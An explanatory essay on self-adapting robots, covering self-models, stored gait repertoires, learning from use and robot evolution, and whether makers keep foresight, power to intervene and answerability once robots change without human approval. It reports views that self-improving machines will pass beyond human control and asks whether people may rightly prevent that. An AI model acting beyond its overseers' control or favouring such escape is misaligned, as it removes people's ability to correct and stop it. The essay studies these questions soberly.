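# Self-adapting robots and the limits of their makers' control

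## The argument and its terms

A self-adapting robot assesses its own performance while in use and changes its behaviour, and sometimes its body, in response. Engineers want such robots because machines working on pavements, at search-and-rescue sites and in hospital corridors keep encountering situations that nobody planned for. Roboticists and philosophers disagree about whether the makers of such a robot (the people and firms that design, train, build and sell it) still control it once it has altered itself without human approval.

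In June 2010, Scientific American's *Machine Self-awareness*, by the journalist Larry Greenemeier, collected four people's views on machines that teach themselves, copy themselves and adapt. Hod Lipson, a mechanical engineer then at Cornell University, thought machines would have to look after themselves as their tasks grew more complex, because the less people can foresee, the more a machine must adapt and decide on its own. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and philosopher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, did not think this meant losing control. He said that machines follow the logic of their programming and that responsible use would let people control the future. His one exception was a weapon that somebody fits with enhanced machine intelligence out of public view. The futurist Ray Kurzweil did not expect a sudden invasion either, but he thought self-improving machines would eventually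 pass beyond human ability to control or even understand them. His earlier article, Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), also predicted that the machines' own creations would eclipse them in turn.

Will Wright, who created the Sims games and co-founded a robotics workshop in Berkeley, belongs on neither side. He reasoned that a machine that understands its own construction can design an improved version, that machine generations can pass in hours, and that better machines would then appear with no humans involved. This scared him more than most other scenarios for humanity's fate, but he also wondered whether people had any business preventing it, and asked whether the dinosaurs should have legislated against the growth of the mammals.

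The piece appeared in Scientific American's *12 Events That Will Change Everything*, in which the editors rated how likely each event was to happen by 2050. They rated machine self-awareness "likely". A blogger complained, in *Yawn, World Remade*, that editors who believed that rating would give the subject far more than 700 words. The 2010 discussion tied adaptation closely to self-awareness, and Lipson thought that learning how to learn leads toward consciousness. The question of control arises even for much simpler machines, whether or not adaptation is linked to self-awareness.

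### A hospital robot with a bent wheel

A hypothetical delivery robot carries medicines and linen between a hospital's pharmacy, stores and wards. Kernbach (2011), in *Robot Companions*, an overview of robot technology, puts service robots of this general kind at 0.5 to 2 cubic metres, with 50 to 500 watt-hours of energy on board. At three in the morning, the robot bends a drive wheel on the lip of a lift. The command that used to send it straight down the corridor now makes it curve into the wall. The technician doesn't arrive until seven, and a ward is waiting for an antibiotic.

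The robot could stop and ask a human to approve a change before making it, which is called referral. Or it could try a few short movements, compare where each one took it with where it should have gone, and settle on a new way to drive, perhaps slowly and in reverse with the bad wheel trailing. If this works, the robot could then meet a patient with a walking frame while moving in a way that nobody at the firm that built it has ever seen.

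### Automated, autonomous, self-adapting

An automated system carries out sequences of actions that its designers fixed in advance. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a driverless underground train as its standard example. Such a system may respond differently to different inputs, but always by rules that allow no deviation. An autonomous system makes some of its own decisions, and autonomy comes in degrees. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler defines machine autonomy as a machine's control over itself, or over some relevant part of its activity.

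*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) uses a two-part definition from the computer scientist Danny Weyns. Viewed from outside, a self-adaptive system handles changes in its surroundings, in itself and in its goals with little or no human help. Internally, it has one part that does the job and a feedback loop that monitors and adjusts that part. *Adaptability Checking in Multi-Level Complex Systems* (2014) quotes a definition of self-adaptive software that includes the trigger for adaptation: the software evaluates its own behaviour and changes it when the evaluation shows a failure or when something better is possible.

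Van Lier and colleagues treat learning and self-modification as part of autonomy, whereas Diemert and Weber separate autonomy from adaptation. The separation is more useful here. A parcel robot that finds its own way along the pavement but runs on a single fixed configuration is autonomous and does not adapt, while an adaptive thermostat adapts but has very little autonomy. The hospital robot was already autonomous before it changed how it drives, and that change made it an example of self-adaptation.

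### What may change

Adaptation can mean anything from changing a setting to redesigning the machine, and an argument that is persuasive about one kind of adaptation may be weak about another. The levels below run from the smallest change to the largest.

| What changes | What the makers still fix | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A setting | The options and their limits | The robot switches to a stored profile for poor grip |
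| A learned controller | The measure of success and the learning method | It finds, by trial and error, wheel commands that keep it straight |
| The robot's own subgoals | The final task and general rules for choosing subgoals | It practises tight turns in an empty bay before it resumes deliveries |
| Its body | The parts and the ways they can join | It locks the bent wheel and lowers a spare castor |
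| The design of its successors | The way of coding designs and the test that selects among them | The next model has a wheel layout that no engineer drew |

The lowest level of adaptation is ordinary engineering. Diemert and Weber's parcel robot may carry several profiles, tuned to types of pavement and weather, and pick one as conditions change. A controller is the software that turns what a robot senses into what it does, and engineers call it a policy when it is learned. Instead of writing the behaviour of a learning robot themselves, the makers define a signal that stands for success and use trial and error to find the policy that scores highest on it. Whether such a robot adapts depends on when it learns. Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, describe training a driverless car in simulation, then in controlled field tests, and then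 by fine-tuning on public roads. Only the last stage is adaptation in use, so a robot whose makers trained its policy in the factory and then froze it has learned but does not adapt.

Van Lier and colleagues see a larger break when the robot begins to set its own subgoals. Prescriptive rules fix the content of what a system does, whereas general heuristics fix only the form and leave open which goals it will set itself and which skills it will acquire. The extreme case is open-ended learning, in which the robot sets its own practice goals instead of solving one task that someone gave it. They concede that this is remote from most applied robotics, where firms build machines for a purpose, and they do not discuss the choice of final goals.

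Among self-adaptive systems, a changing body is peculiar to robots. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) points out that adaptation in most such systems means reconfiguring components, shifting resources or tuning parameters, all inside the computer. A robot's physical form may also change during operation, most obviously in modular robots that rearrange their units, and the software then has to keep track of the robot's current form. The top rung includes robot evolution, which produces new robots by varying and selecting the coded designs of earlier ones. Kernbach remarked in 2011 that researchers were putting little effort into understanding how predictable such processes are. Lipson had made the related point that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, presuppose a human programmer and become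 hard to obey once robots program one another.

A robot's position on the ladder is a poor guide to its autonomy. Wheeler borrows from the philosopher Margaret Boden three questions about the mechanisms that direct a machine's behaviour: how far the machine's own past experience has shaped them, how far they arose within the machine rather than from an outside design, and how far the machine can reflect on and modify them. By those measures, a robot that only adjusts its settings, but does so from years of its own experience, might count as more autonomous than one that changes shape on a timetable.

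### Three senses of control

Writers on the subject use "control" for at least three different things, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

Foresight is the ability to say in advance, in fine or coarse detail, what the robot will do. The makers of the hospital robot could not have predicted the slow crawl in reverse, though they may have known that the robot would never exceed walking pace. Bringsjord (2006) and his co-authors sought coarse foresight when they asked how people could know ahead of time that a robot's behaviour would stay within ethical codes that human overseers had affirmed. Foresight can also extend to the robot's surroundings. Kernbach's account of adaptability includes the designer's ability to forecast how the surroundings will react to the robot's response, which in the corridor means forecasting what the patient with the walking frame will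 do.

The power to intervene is the ability to limit, correct or stop the robot. A night nurse within reach of a stop button has this power even with no idea what the robot will do next. People can lose it when a machine acts too fast for them to respond. Vallor and Bekey contrast an oncologist, who has time to investigate a computer's surprising treatment recommendation, with the supervisor of a self-driving car, who may have no time at all. A robot moving slowly down a corridor is closer to the oncologist's case, provided that someone is awake and nearby.

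Answerability means that others can rightly hold someone responsible for what the robot does. Vallor and Bekey argue that humans are always morally accountable, in a deep sense, for machines that exist by deliberate human design. They also ask who should answer for an error that no programmer introduced or could have specifically predicted. Philosophers discuss such cases as responsibility gaps. Answerability can exist without the other two senses of control. For example, a hospital manager who has accepted responsibility for the robot in writing may be asleep at home, unaware of what it is about to do and unable to intervene.

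### The argument in five steps

The argument against releasing such robots runs as follows.

1. Robots meet situations that their makers did not foresee.
2. Self-adapting robots change their behaviour in those situations without referral.
3. So the makers cannot foresee what these robots will do.
4. What makers cannot foresee, they cannot fully control.
5. Makers ought to release only what they can control.

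The conclusion that makers ought not to release robots that adapt without referral follows only if "control" means the same thing in steps 4 and 5. If it means foresight, step 4 is nearly true by definition and step 5 is a severe demand. If it means the power to intervene, step 5 sounds reasonable but step 4 needs a defence. Step 4 also refers to controlling something "fully", which is slightly different from simply controlling it.

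Hardly anyone denies step 1. Diemert and Weber imagine a city that paints some pavement edges bright red at short notice, after which a delivery robot may no longer detect where the pavement ends. Makers can reduce the problem by confining the robot to fair weather and a few well-kept streets, but this makes it less useful and may still leave a good deal of uncertainty. Step 2 is a choice, since makers could require the robot to refer to a human every time. Wheeler objects that a self-driving car that must consult a human before it classifies or acts is not autonomous in any reasonable sense, and that its owners lose the benefits they bought it for. A hospital could tolerate referral more easily than a motorist could, though the robot and the antibiotic would have to wait until seven.

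Lipson and the engineers who want adaptation treat step 1 as the reason for step 2. They mainly dispute step 5, because a robot that cannot adapt has drawbacks too; as Diemert and Weber observe, the safest delivery robot is one that stays in the garage. Some also dispute step 4. Sartaj and colleagues describe a design in which each planned change, even one nobody foresaw, must pass a software safety check before the robot carries it out.

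Bringsjord also disputes step 4. He argues that a machine gains no mysterious power by changing its behaviour, and that proper programming continues to bind it. Kurzweil accepts the loss of control that step 4 describes, at least for machines that improve themselves, and those who welcome that prospect reject step 5. Wright is torn over step 5 because he dreads the outcome but doubts that humans are entitled to forbid it.

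Vallor and Bekey come nearest to accepting the whole argument. They call it "plainly irresponsible" to let meaningful control or oversight of an artificial agent slip away, but they do not ask for a ban. They say responsible makers should release a self-learning system only when its failure rate in controlled settings is markedly lower than that of the average human doing the same task. They also weigh the harm of withholding such systems where human error already injures people. Van Lier and colleagues accept step 3 but replace step 5. Because full control of these robots is not possible, they would permit release if the residual risk (the risk left after all safety measures) is limited, if imposing it on the people exposed can be publicly justified, and if the assessment stays open to revision.

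## How robots change their own behaviour

Engineers usually describe self-adaptation as a feedback loop called MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. According to Sartaj and colleagues, the robot collects data from its sensors, components and surroundings, analyses the data to establish its present state and anticipate problems, then plans a change and carries it out. All four phases draw on a shared store of knowledge about past experience, conditions and the results of earlier changes, which the robot keeps up to date. An extended version, MAPLE-K, adds a safety check on each plan.

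In the hospital corridor, the robot monitors itself by comparing the turns of each wheel with the path it actually took. It must then analyse any drift to tell a bent wheel from a wet floor, perhaps by checking whether the drift continues past the next set of doors. It might plan to crawl slowly in reverse. After a few metres, it records whether its path was straight, and it can use that record the next time it starts to drift.

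MAPE-K leaves open where the plans come from. Conventionally, engineers write contingency plans for damage in advance, and the robot diagnoses its fault and looks up the matching plan. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) explain in *Robots that can adapt like animals* that this often fails because sensors for self-diagnosis are expensive, the diagnosis may be wrong, and nobody can write a plan for every possible kind of damage to a complex machine. Monitoring can fail too. Dusparic and Cardozo (2021) point out in *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems* that a system may lack the means to sense or represent a new situation. For instance, it has to establish that the weather matters before it can use a temperature reading. They distinguish known unknowns, which a system has never met but has some means of handling, from unknown unknowns, which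 neither the system nor its designers foresaw. A broken leg is usually a known unknown, because the designers know that legs break but can't say which leg will.

Researchers have tried to use something more flexible than a list in the planning phase. Some give the robot a model of its own body, or a large stock of behaviours to try out. Others let it learn as it works, or evolve new controllers and bodies. In nearly every case, a person still has to decide what counts as good performance.

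### Learning a model of the body

A self-model is a robot's own learned description of its body, which it uses to predict the effects of its movements. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. The robot started without a plan of how its parts fitted together. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then produced 15 candidate models that might explain the tilt, and searched for the movement whose predicted effects differed most between the models. The robot performed that movement, the program revised the models to fit the result, and the cycle repeated. Bongard told Scientific American that this was a rough analogue of natural selection, because the fitter self-models propagated and the others died off.

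After 16 movements, the program used the best model to work out a way of walking in simulation, which the robot then carried out. The researchers deliberately kept the number of movements low because they had space exploration in mind. Bongard explained in Machine Design's *Self-aware robot adapts to injury* that an injured robot on Mars should not flail about and make its injuries worse.

Across 30 runs, the program found the correct layout of the body 13 times, while two versions that picked their movements at random found it seven and eight times. The researchers then removed part of a leg. The program kept the layout and re-estimated only the sizes of the limbs. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, and the program's estimates were off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the random versions. The intact robot had moved like an inchworm, and the damaged one hobbled. The program's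 success rate was not high, and a robot with no outside description of its body cannot directly check whether its model is accurate. The best clue was how closely the candidate models agreed, which tracked their accuracy only loosely.

Lipson's group, by then at Columbia University, later replaced the tilt sensors with a single ordinary camera. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; journal version 2025) describes experiments on arms with four joints. An arm moved through its range in nine-degree steps while the camera took 12,000 small pictures. The researchers set aside 2,000 of these for testing and used the rest to train and tune a neural network. Given a point in space and the four joint angles, the network estimates whether the arm occupies that point and whether the point is visible to the camera. Adding up these estimates along each line of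 sight gives a predicted silhouette, and training reduces the difference between that silhouette and the real one. To move the arm to a target, a program searches for joint angles that the network predicts will put the arm's tip there. One arm traced a spiral and moved around obstacles this way, although the researchers had supplied the obstacles' positions.

Hu and colleagues simulated damage by fitting a bent 3D-printed link. The camera's pictures no longer matched the predicted silhouettes, which revealed that something had changed, and retraining on new pictures made them match again. The researchers compared retraining with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pictures. Even at one position a second, the largest set would take nearly three hours to collect, which would be a long delay on a hospital ward. The test conditions also made the task easier. The camera stood a metre away, the background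 was plain, and the researchers had painted the arms to make them stand out. They describe the method as needing no prior knowledge of how the joints move, but the network takes the rotations of the first two joints as given.

A robot that repairs its self-model has to judge when the repair is good enough, and recent work shows how this judgement can go wrong. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, also learn a robot's appearance from pictures, but they work out its joint axes separately, by measuring where the end of the arm goes. On a real arm with six joints, their self-model predicted the position of the tip with a median error of 6.4 mm over 15 poses, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the standard model. But the standard model did better on the 12 targets that both models could reach without feedback, with a median error of 4.8 mm compared with 6.0 mm for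 the self-model.

Chen and Tan then compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in their joint axes. The two models produced about equally good pictures, and changing the background from white to black reversed which one scored higher. Yet one model misplaced the arm's tip by 34 mm on average and the other by 2.5 mm. In a reaching test, the software found joint angles that put each model's tip within about 0.03 mm of the target, but when the arm carried out the commands, it missed by 7.6 mm with one model and 2.3 mm with the other. A robot that assesses its self-model only by comparing pictures could therefore accept a bad one. This is a problem for the camera-only approach, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on flat images for evaluation was a compromise.

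Humans still decide much of how robots model themselves. Bongard and his colleagues chose the range of possible bodies, the number of test movements and the goal of moving forward. Chen and Tan supplied the order in which the joints connect, and an external camera provided the independent measurements on the real arm. All of these are laboratory demonstrations. Chen and Tan tested control on real hardware with one arm and 15 targets.

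### Choosing from a stored repertoire

When Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot is damaged, it tries different ways of walking until one works well enough, without working out what has broken. But trial and error is normally slow. Thirty-six numbers describe each of the robot's gaits, and a standard search through all the combinations found nothing that worked.

They solved this by doing most of the searching before the robot went into use. A program generated random gaits in a simulator and sorted them by type, defined by the share of time each of the six legs spends on the ground. It then repeatedly picked a stored gait, altered it at random and simulated the result. It kept the new gait if it was faster than the stored one of the same type, or if it had no gait of that type yet. After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks on one computer, the program had a map of roughly 13,000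 gaits, each with a predicted speed.

The robot turns to the map when its speed drops by more than a set amount. The predictions come from a simulation of an undamaged robot on flat ground, so they may now be badly wrong. To choose which gait to try next, the software adds an allowance for uncertainty to each prediction and takes the gait with the highest total:

next gait = the gait *x* for which μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*) is largest

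Here μ(*x*) is the predicted speed of gait *x*, σ(*x*) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ is a number that the designers choose. The larger κ is, the more the robot favours gaits with uncertain predictions over those with the highest predicted speeds. Cully and colleagues set κ at 0.05.

Each trial also changes the predictions for similar gaits. After one trial, and leaving measurement error aside, the correction is simple:

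new prediction = old prediction + similarity × (measured speed − predicted speed of the gait just tried)

Suppose there are only three gaits. All the numbers in this example are invented. The map predicts 0.30 metres per second for gait A, 0.28 for B and 0.25 for C. Gait B closely resembles A, with a similarity of 0.72, while C resembles neither. No gait has had a real trial yet, so all three get the same allowance of 0.05.

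| Gait | Before any trial | After A yields 0.05 | After C yields 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 (tried first) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.28 + 0.05 = 0.33 | 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 | 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 |
| C | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 (tried next) | 0.24 (kept) |

The robot tries A and measures a speed of only 0.05, which is 0.25 below the prediction. B's prediction therefore falls by 0.72 × 0.25, or 0.18, to 0.10. B's allowance also shrinks, because the trial of A gave some information about B. The robot skips B, even though it was the second-best gait on the original map, and tries C, which yields 0.24. The search stops when a gait's measured speed reaches at least 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted for any gait. No remaining prediction is higher than 0.24, so the robot keeps C. One bad result can thus rule out a family of gaits that probably depend on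 the same broken leg.

The real robot had a limit of 20 trials, which it reached in only 2 of 240 experiments. With one leg missing, a standard hand-designed gait slowed from 0.24 to 0.04 metres per second, while the search found gaits with a median speed of 0.21. With two legs missing, the standard gait reached 0.05 and the new ones a median of 0.17. The robot typically recovered from damage in about a minute and eight trials. Cully and colleagues also tried the method on an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. They damaged the arm in 14 different ways, and it usually found a way to compensate in under 30 seconds.

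These results are good by the researchers' measure, which in the walking experiments was how far the robot moved in a set direction in five seconds. The score did not reward steadiness or keeping clear of people, so a hospital robot with the same kind of score could settle on a fast lurch down the middle of the corridor and still count as fully recovered. The distance readings could also be wrong. When a damaged robot flipped over, its camera system sometimes recorded several metres of travel, which might have given the fall a high score. The researchers therefore counted any reading below zero or above two metres as zero.

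The designers choose the score, the features that distinguish types of gait, the drop in speed that triggers the search, and the rule for stopping. They also have the complete list of gaits before the robot leaves the workshop, so they could in principle inspect any gait it might later use. But 13,000 gaits are a lot to inspect, and the simulation doesn't show how each one will look on a robot with a missing leg. Cully and colleagues demonstrated the method on laboratory machines, not in a product.

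### Learning from use

A stored repertoire helps a robot recover abilities it has lost, but robots that handle household objects may never have been reliable in the first place. Many of these robots now run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements. *π∗0.6*, by the robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025), describes a way for such a model to keep improving from what happens when robots use it.

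The company starts with a general model trained on recorded data. It then has a robot use the model on a particular task, and collects the robot's own attempts along with corrections that people make while it works. From this experience, the company estimates the advantage of the robot's actions, meaning how much better or worse an action turned out than the usual result in that situation. It then trains the model further with these estimates as an additional input, so the model learns to tell good attempts from poor ones and can learn from both. The company reports that robots trained in this way folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes, and made espresso on a professional machine. By the company's own figures, on some of the hardest tasks the method more than doubled the amount of work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

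Of the methods described here, this is the closest to everyday work, but it is also one of the least independent. People choose the task and the reward, step in to correct mistakes, and run the further training. A robot that folds shirts badly gets better only after its makers train a new version of the model, which they can test before any robot uses it. The method is therefore a borderline case of self-adaptation.

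Open-ended learning involves much less human direction. Van Lier and colleagues describe the robot's general task as learning as much as possible over its lifetime about how to interact with its surroundings. In one common form, the robot generates its own reward signals for novelty, surprise or improvement in a skill. These signals lead it to discover new goals, which it then practises achieving. Suppose the hospital robot pushes open a swing door with its corner by accident. The event is new, so the robot stores "door open" as a goal and tries to repeat it. It keeps practising while its success rate is rising, and moves on once it has mastered the door or stopped improving. Nobody asked it to learn to open doors, though the skill could be useful on the next delivery.

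The designers of an open-ended learning robot fix the signals and the general rules for generating goals, and may also fix a final purpose. Van Lier and colleagues note that the purpose limits the settings in which the robot works, but that designers still cannot fully anticipate what it will learn there. They think these techniques could help applied robots when instructions are vague or the surroundings keep changing, but for now open-ended learning is mainly used in research.

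A robot goes a step further when it changes a goal that somebody gave it. Dusparic and Cardozo consider what a system should do when it can no longer achieve its goal. It would have to recognise this, decide whether partial success is better than none, and find a suitable substitute. It could then adopt the substitute or propose it to a human, and the designers can state in advance which goals it may modify. They expected goal changes during operation to need significant further research. Proposing a substitute is a form of referral, and it seems well suited to the hospital robot. If the lift has failed and the robot can't reach the ward, it could report which places it can still reach and let the night staff decide where to collect the antibiotic.

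### Breeding robots

Evolutionary methods can change a robot's controller, its body or both. Changing only the controller is the simplest to do on real robots. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, review research in which groups of robots evolve their controllers while they work. Each robot carries a genome, a coded description of its controller, and records how well it performs its task. When two robots come within range of each other, they exchange genomes. After a set time, or when its virtual energy runs out, each robot selects one or more of the genomes it has collected, mixes or randomly alters them, and switches to the controller that the new genome describes.

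No central computer supervises any of this. Bredeche and colleagues say that the robots assess and adapt their own behaviour "without referral to external oversight". This is almost exactly step 2 of the argument for keeping such robots off the market. They present it as an advantage, since it lets people send robots into situations that nobody can model accurately beforehand. It also avoids the "reality gap", the difference between a controller's performance in simulation and on a physical robot.

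In many of these systems, the designers specify a score, such as speed, number of collisions or quantity of objects collected. Other systems have no score. Their genomes still compete, because some make a robot more likely to meet others and pass its genome on, and those genomes spread whether or not they are useful to people. The designers of these systems set the rules for exchange and variation but don't specify what the robots should be good at. Bredeche and colleagues trace the field back to around 2000 and describe it as a maturing area of research.

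Evolving the body as well requires some way to build it. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) distinguish a robot's genotype, its coded specification, from its phenotype, the physical machine. Machines that do better in tests have a higher chance of becoming parents. A program creates a new genotype by randomly changing one parent's code or mixing the codes of two parents. Something then has to build the robot that the new code describes.

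The first step is ordinary computing. The second is the main technical obstacle, because no 3D printer can yet produce a complete working robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors. The practical alternative is to print the structural parts and keep a stock of ready-made components. Industrial robot arms collect and assemble the pieces, and the new robot then receives its software.

Eiben and colleagues list the landmarks in robot evolution, most of which cover only part of the process. In 2000, the GOLEM project evolved bodies and controllers together in simulation and built a robot only afterwards. A modular robot in 2005 could construct a replica of itself, but identical copies have no variation for selection to act on. In 2015, a semi-automated system in Cambridge built successive generations of modular robots from genetic codes and tested each one in the real world. Those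 robots had no sensors, and only one existed at a time, so they could not live and compete as a population. In the Robot Baby Project of 2016, robots shared an environment, and their offspring were added to it once built. By 2019, the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration between British and Dutch universities, could build robots with sensors from their genetic codes without manual assembly.

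That project aimed to cover the whole cycle. Its plan follows the Triangle of Life, which Nitschke and Eiben, in *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, divide into construction, infancy and mature life. Infancy is necessary because a new robot may have a body that no existing controller fits, perhaps with more legs or fewer wheels than its parents had. It has to learn to move before it can do anything else, and robots that fail to learn leave the system without reproducing. The plan also includes a simulated population with the same genetic code, so a physical robot can mate with a simulated one, and the makers can try out a promising simulated design in hardware. Using simulation saves time and materials, since evolution produces many failures and failed robots are expensive.

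Ágoston Eiben, a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and one of the project's leaders, calls this approach second-order engineering, in which people design the process that builds the robot rather than the robot itself. In an interview with Emil Rijcken, he said people still have to specify the language of the genetic code, how codes can mix and mutate, the measure of fitness, the conditions for reproduction, and any learning methods for the young robots. Eiben and colleagues conclude that people have less influence on the end product than in ordinary engineering, and they treat this as the source of new dangers.

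In one experiment, Eiben and his co-workers created 25 bodies and 25 controllers that could work in any combination, and measured the performance of all 625 robots. Performance varied less among robots that shared a body than among robots that shared a controller, so in this system the body did more to determine how well a robot performed. Eiben warned that this result could depend on the set-up. If it holds more widely, makers who know a controller well may still be unable to predict much about how it will behave in an evolved body.

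Nitschke and Eiben wrote that, as of 2022, real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve. The parts of the cycle existed, but nobody had combined them into a system that could keep running. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project had set out to develop robots that could clean up nuclear power plants. Eiben told Rijcken that the project would not reach that goal, though he thought another four years of funding would be enough to make it work.

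He also distinguished two uses of the technology by how much control people keep. On a robot breeding farm, people supervise selection over many generations, much as farmers do with cattle, and stop when they have a good design. They then manufacture copies of it, for example to monitor a rainforest where nobody knows in advance whether wheels or legs would work better. Eiben thought such farms were possible within five years if the money was available. In the other use, a colony of robots on a distant planet keeps evolving without direct human oversight, adapting first to survive and later to build houses for people. He thought that was ten or fifteen years away.

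## The case for robots that adapt without asking

Engineers who build self-adapting robots mostly defend them on practical grounds. When a robot meets a situation its makers didn't plan for, it can carry on as before, stop, or change its behaviour. Carrying on may injure somebody, and stopping may leave a job that people depend on undone. They argue that the robot should therefore change its behaviour, and do so without asking a human when asking would take too long.

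The list is bound to have gaps, because conditions combine. Suppose the hospital robot has ten parts that can each be sound or faulty, and that it works on five kinds of floor with four kinds of load. Those conditions combine in 2¹⁰ × 5 × 4 = 20,480 ways, without counting people in the corridor. Its makers may have considered bent wheels, wet vinyl and full linen cages separately but never together. Dusparic and Cardozo call it unfeasible to capture all possible changes in advance, and impossible when the changes are unknown.

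However, a single instruction to stop and call for help would cover every situation the makers missed. The argument therefore depends less on how many such situations there are than on how much is lost when a robot stops to ask.

### Too many robots to look after

Hod Lipson has made the practical case for many years. In Scientific American's *Automaton, Know Thyself*, he said that factory robots are superhumanly precise while everything is in its place, "but if a bolt falls out of place, game over." He thought this was why so few robots worked in homes, which are much less orderly than factories. In Quanta Magazine's *Curious About Consciousness?* (2019), he extended the argument to driverless cars. When a wheel falls off or a motor slows down, a robot's model of itself suddenly becomes wrong, and this matters far more in a car than a misplaced screw does on a production line.

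Elsewhere Lipson gives a different reason, the labour of looking after robots. "We humans cannot afford to constantly baby these robots," he said of the camera-based self-model in Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves*. His co-author Yuhang Hu imagined a welding arm in a car factory that gets knocked out of line, watches itself, corrects its movements and goes back to work without halting production. Lipson made the same point about *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), which describes robots built from magnetic bars that can take in more bars. One of them added a bar, used it like a walking stick and went downhill 66.5 per cent faster, according to Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*. In ASME's *A Self-Aware Robot that Repairs Itself*, Lipson said there would be "too many robots" for people to take care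 of.

The labour argument would hold even if makers could foresee everything, since somebody still has to fix the faults they expected. But it mainly supports robots that carry out their own repairs, and approving a repair usually takes much less work than doing one. If 200 hospital robots each ask three questions during a ten-hour night, they produce one question a minute, and one person can keep up if each answer takes 20 seconds. With 2,000 robots, it would take at least four people working without breaks. Larger fleets therefore need more people to answer questions, but how many depends on how often each robot has to ask.

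### Places people cannot go

Engineers who evolve robots also argue that they often don't know what kind of robot will suit a mine, a nuclear plant or another planet. According to Communications of the ACM, nobody knows in advance the best design for a disused nuclear power plant. Eiben told Rijcken that conventionally engineered robots work only in predictable, structured settings such as warehouses.

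His colleague Emma Hart argued in The Conversation that the whole process would have to run without human oversight on other planets. This is much further off than damage recovery. Hale, another member of the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, told Digital Trends that a fully autonomous system evolving robots for a real task was "several decades away", much longer than the ten or fifteen years Eiben gave for a colony in space.

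The nuclear example is a weaker case for robots that adapt without asking than the planetary one. Radiation keeps people out of the building, but they can watch the robots from outside and approve each new design before anything goes in. Eiben's supervised breeding farm would work this way. The sea floor falls between the two. Radio hardly penetrates seawater and sound carries little data, so a robot may be able to send a short question but not the video a human would need to answer it.

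### What a question to Earth costs

Mars is the clearest example of how long a robot may have to wait if it asks a human what to do. The European Space Agency's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* puts the one-way signal time at around 4 to 24 minutes, depending on where the planets are. New Space Economy calculates about 3 to 22 minutes from the distances. On the agency's figures, a question and its answer take 8 to 48 minutes, even if the person on Earth replies instantly.

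The delay also depends on what the robot has to ask about. If Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot were on Mars and needed approval for each of its usual eight trials, its one-minute recovery would take at least 64 minutes and perhaps almost six and a half hours. If it asked once for permission to run the whole search, it would wait for only one reply, but the person approving the search would not know which gaits the robot would try.

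Sometimes a robot cannot get an answer from its operators. Roughly every two years, the Sun comes almost between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio signals for about two weeks. *Communications with Curiosity during solar conjunction*, a study of the 2019 interruption, describes how the operators of NASA's Curiosity rover stop sending commands during this period and the rover follows long-term plans that they sent weeks in advance.

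Crewed missions also move decisions away from Earth. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2024) report in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* that more than 80 people on the ground are ready to help a crew in orbit when something unexpected happens. On a Mars mission, the crew would have to do the creative problem-solving. Because humans would still make the decisions, this example supports giving authority to the people close enough to use it, and to software only where no person is close enough.

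NASA's newer rover, Perseverance, has more freedom. It steers around obstacles by itself, while people on Earth use satellite pictures to mark deep sand and other large hazards that it must avoid. Axios' *NASA's Perseverance rover prepares for its longest Mars drive yet* (2022) reports that it can drive four to five times faster than Curiosity this way. People may also be doing less of the route planning. In December 2025, according to R&D World, the rover made drives of 210 and 246 metres on routes planned with vision-language models. This is autonomy rather than self-adaptation, but it shows that a robot can work without constantly consulting people and still stay within limits they set.

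### A supervisor who is asleep

In the hospital, a signal takes no noticeable time, so the delay comes from waiting for a person to respond. A technician who was awake could answer in seconds, but at three in the morning the technician is at home and the night nurse has patients to see to. Even a short wait can matter if the robot is already moving. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* found that delays of a few seconds to a minute make it harder for ground staff to catch fast-developing problems.

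Hiring someone to watch the robots would help less than it seems. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants that largely run themselves. Even a highly motivated person, she wrote, cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. People who rarely run a process by hand also lose the skill, and they need time to work out its state before they can take over. As automation improves, they get less practice and are left with harder problems.

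Some of this applies less to a robot that refers questions to a person, because it can sound an alarm and nobody has to watch a screen. But the technician it wakes still has to understand a situation he has not been following, and he may have had only two such calls that year. A fast answer may also be a bad one. Karasinski (2025), reviewing research for NASA, cites an experiment in which teams took significantly longer to repair faults when their communication was delayed, but teams without a delay may have been more prone to incorrect repairs.

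Bainbridge's argument also counts against robots that adapt without asking. If a robot handles everything it can by itself and calls for help only when it fails, its human supervisors step in less often, but they become the out-of-practice operators she described and are probably worse at stepping in when they have to.

### Will the robots always stay within bounds?

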